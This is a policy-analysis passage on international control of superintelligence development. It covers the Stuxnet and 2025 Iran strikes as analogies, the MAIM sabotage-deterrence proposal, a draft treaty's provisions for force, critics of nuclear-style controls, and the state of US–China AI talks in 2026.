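Stuxnet, which reporters have traced to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Nobody died, and the Iranians spent months looking for faults in their own work. But Iran's output of low-enriched uranium kept rising. American officials claimed the worm had delayed Iran by one and a half to two years, though outside analysts doubted the delay was that long. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, where anyone could study it.

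In June 2025 a 12-day Israeli and American campaign did far more damage. It destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except a new one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but never let inspectors visit, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, American intelligence officials estimated that it had been delayed by only months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

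More than a year later, nobody outside Iran can confirm either estimate. The IAEA cannot say where Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is, or where another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels is. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the 60 percent uranium had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The heaviest fighting of the second war ended in April without serious negotiations on the nuclear programme. On 12 November, Trump suggested he did not need a deal.

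The attacks clearly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and Iran has not tested a bomb. But the attacks also ended the inspections that would show how long the delay will last, and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a weapon. Iran may never rebuild its program, like Syria after its reactor was bombed, or it may try harder to build a weapon, as Iraq did.

An attack on a data centre would have a similar weakness. Bombs could destroy the chips, which are expensive and slow to replace. But a copy of the half-trained model on a drive in another city would let training continue on other chips. Hiding a drive is much easier than hiding several hundred kilograms of uranium. Attacks would therefore work best early in a training run, or against a country that could not get more chips.

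### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on such attacks without a treaty. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

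Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy targets and no rival could safely ignore a bid for superintelligence. To keep the threat from causing a war, they suggest that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. They also suggest tighter controls on chips.

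MAIM avoids the hardest problem of a treaty, since no country has to sign anything. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubt that it would be stable. MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on an uncertain guess about what a rival's software will soon be able to do, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice.

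Timing an attack is difficult, because acting early risks a war over a harmless project, while waiting risks letting the rival finish training the model. A government that feared sabotage would also bury its data centres, scatter them or put them near civilians, making them harder to attack and inspect. Iran had put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain before anyone bombed it.

MAIM is probably a fair description of what might happen if one country pulled far ahead and its rivals were frightened enough. As a policy, it depends on knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for, as a treaty would, but it gives nobody a reason to reveal that information. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay in which he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according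 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The case for force in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues also accept sabotage and military strikes, but only after diplomacy and sanctions have failed, and on terms members agreed in advance. They justify this by arguing that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone with damage that no country could repair, so no country could treat a rival's project as an internal matter.

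One critic of Gwern's proposal argued that no government would fear faster chips more than the nuclear war it might start by bombing a country under a nuclear umbrella. Others have since argued that the United States and China would take that risk only if they were nearly certain of doom. However, a strike could reduce expected deaths even if doom were much less likely. Suppose a strike carries a one-in-five risk of a war that would kill half of a country's people. If the strike is sure to work, it saves lives on average when the targeted project has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone (0.2 × 0.5). If the strike has an even chance of working, the threshold is 20 percent.

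But leaders don't decide by such calculations alone. They would have to act on contested estimates, and they would certainly be blamed for a war but might get no credit for preventing extinction. President Clinton's officials faced a much clearer danger at Yongbyon in 1994 and did not attack. A threat to attack would be far more credible against a country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

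Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a leader who suspected a secret project might leave the agreement to build superintelligence first. Their proposal would let members keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, but a country that broke out could then start at once. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take ten years or more, and sanctions would have time to work. However, people would lose most of the AI services they now use.

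### Objections to nuclear-style control

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while the main strategic use of nuclear technology is weapons. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips are smuggled, China will learn to make its own, and software keeps reducing the number needed. Third, even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They prefer bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

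Their case is strong for AI as people use it now. No inspectorate could stop people from getting ordinary models, and standards for aircraft or medical software don't require one. Their case is weaker for superintelligence. They concede that a breakthrough there might give its maker a lasting advantage, but set superintelligence aside as an "ambiguous and unproven concept". Anyone who takes that danger seriously wants to prevent the first such system from being built, which a standards body cannot do. Their argument about chips is also weaker than they suggest, because only China looks able to replace the present suppliers within a decade or so.

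Other opponents expect China to sign and then cheat. The strategist Colin Gray argued more generally in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control works only between states that are not hostile enough to need it. China's record gives the opponents some support, since it promised to respect the missile guidelines in the early 1990s while its M-11 parts were going to Pakistan. But Gray's rule has exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under inspection while they were still rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they propose searching for existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations.

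Critics also fear that controlling chips would mean intruding on every person and business that uses computers, and would give governments powers they could use for other purposes. Nuclear controls affect a few plants, and everyone else can use electricity without an inspector's permission, whereas chips are themselves the general-purpose tool.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, open procedures and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but not for those who doubt it is coming.

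How intrusive the controls became would depend mainly on the size of the training runs they had to stop. Stopping runs of 10^27 FLOP would affect a few large companies. The draft treaty would already cover laboratories with more than 16 H100s and have agencies question researchers about their work. If training methods kept improving, people would eventually be able to do dangerous training on home computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would not be "morally desirable" even if it worked. They propose restricting research partly to avoid such monitoring, which would protect computer owners' privacy but limit scientists' freedom.

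Supporters of a halt reply to most of these objections that leaders who shared a fear of extinction would have no reason to cheat. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Both governments would also have to be about equally afraid, because the less frightened one would have more reason to cheat.

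### US–China talks by December 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss the dangers of AI, but not a limit on computing power. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's aims would include keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

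The leaders met again in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue". Both promised a further exchange in or by November.

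The channel would need rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

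After Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". A promise about military decisions is also nearly impossible to inspect, because it concerns how commanders use software rather than how much hardware they have.

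The two governments are still opponents on chips. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed watching. He says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Some members of Congress disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

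Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, says that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need approval from both the United States and China.
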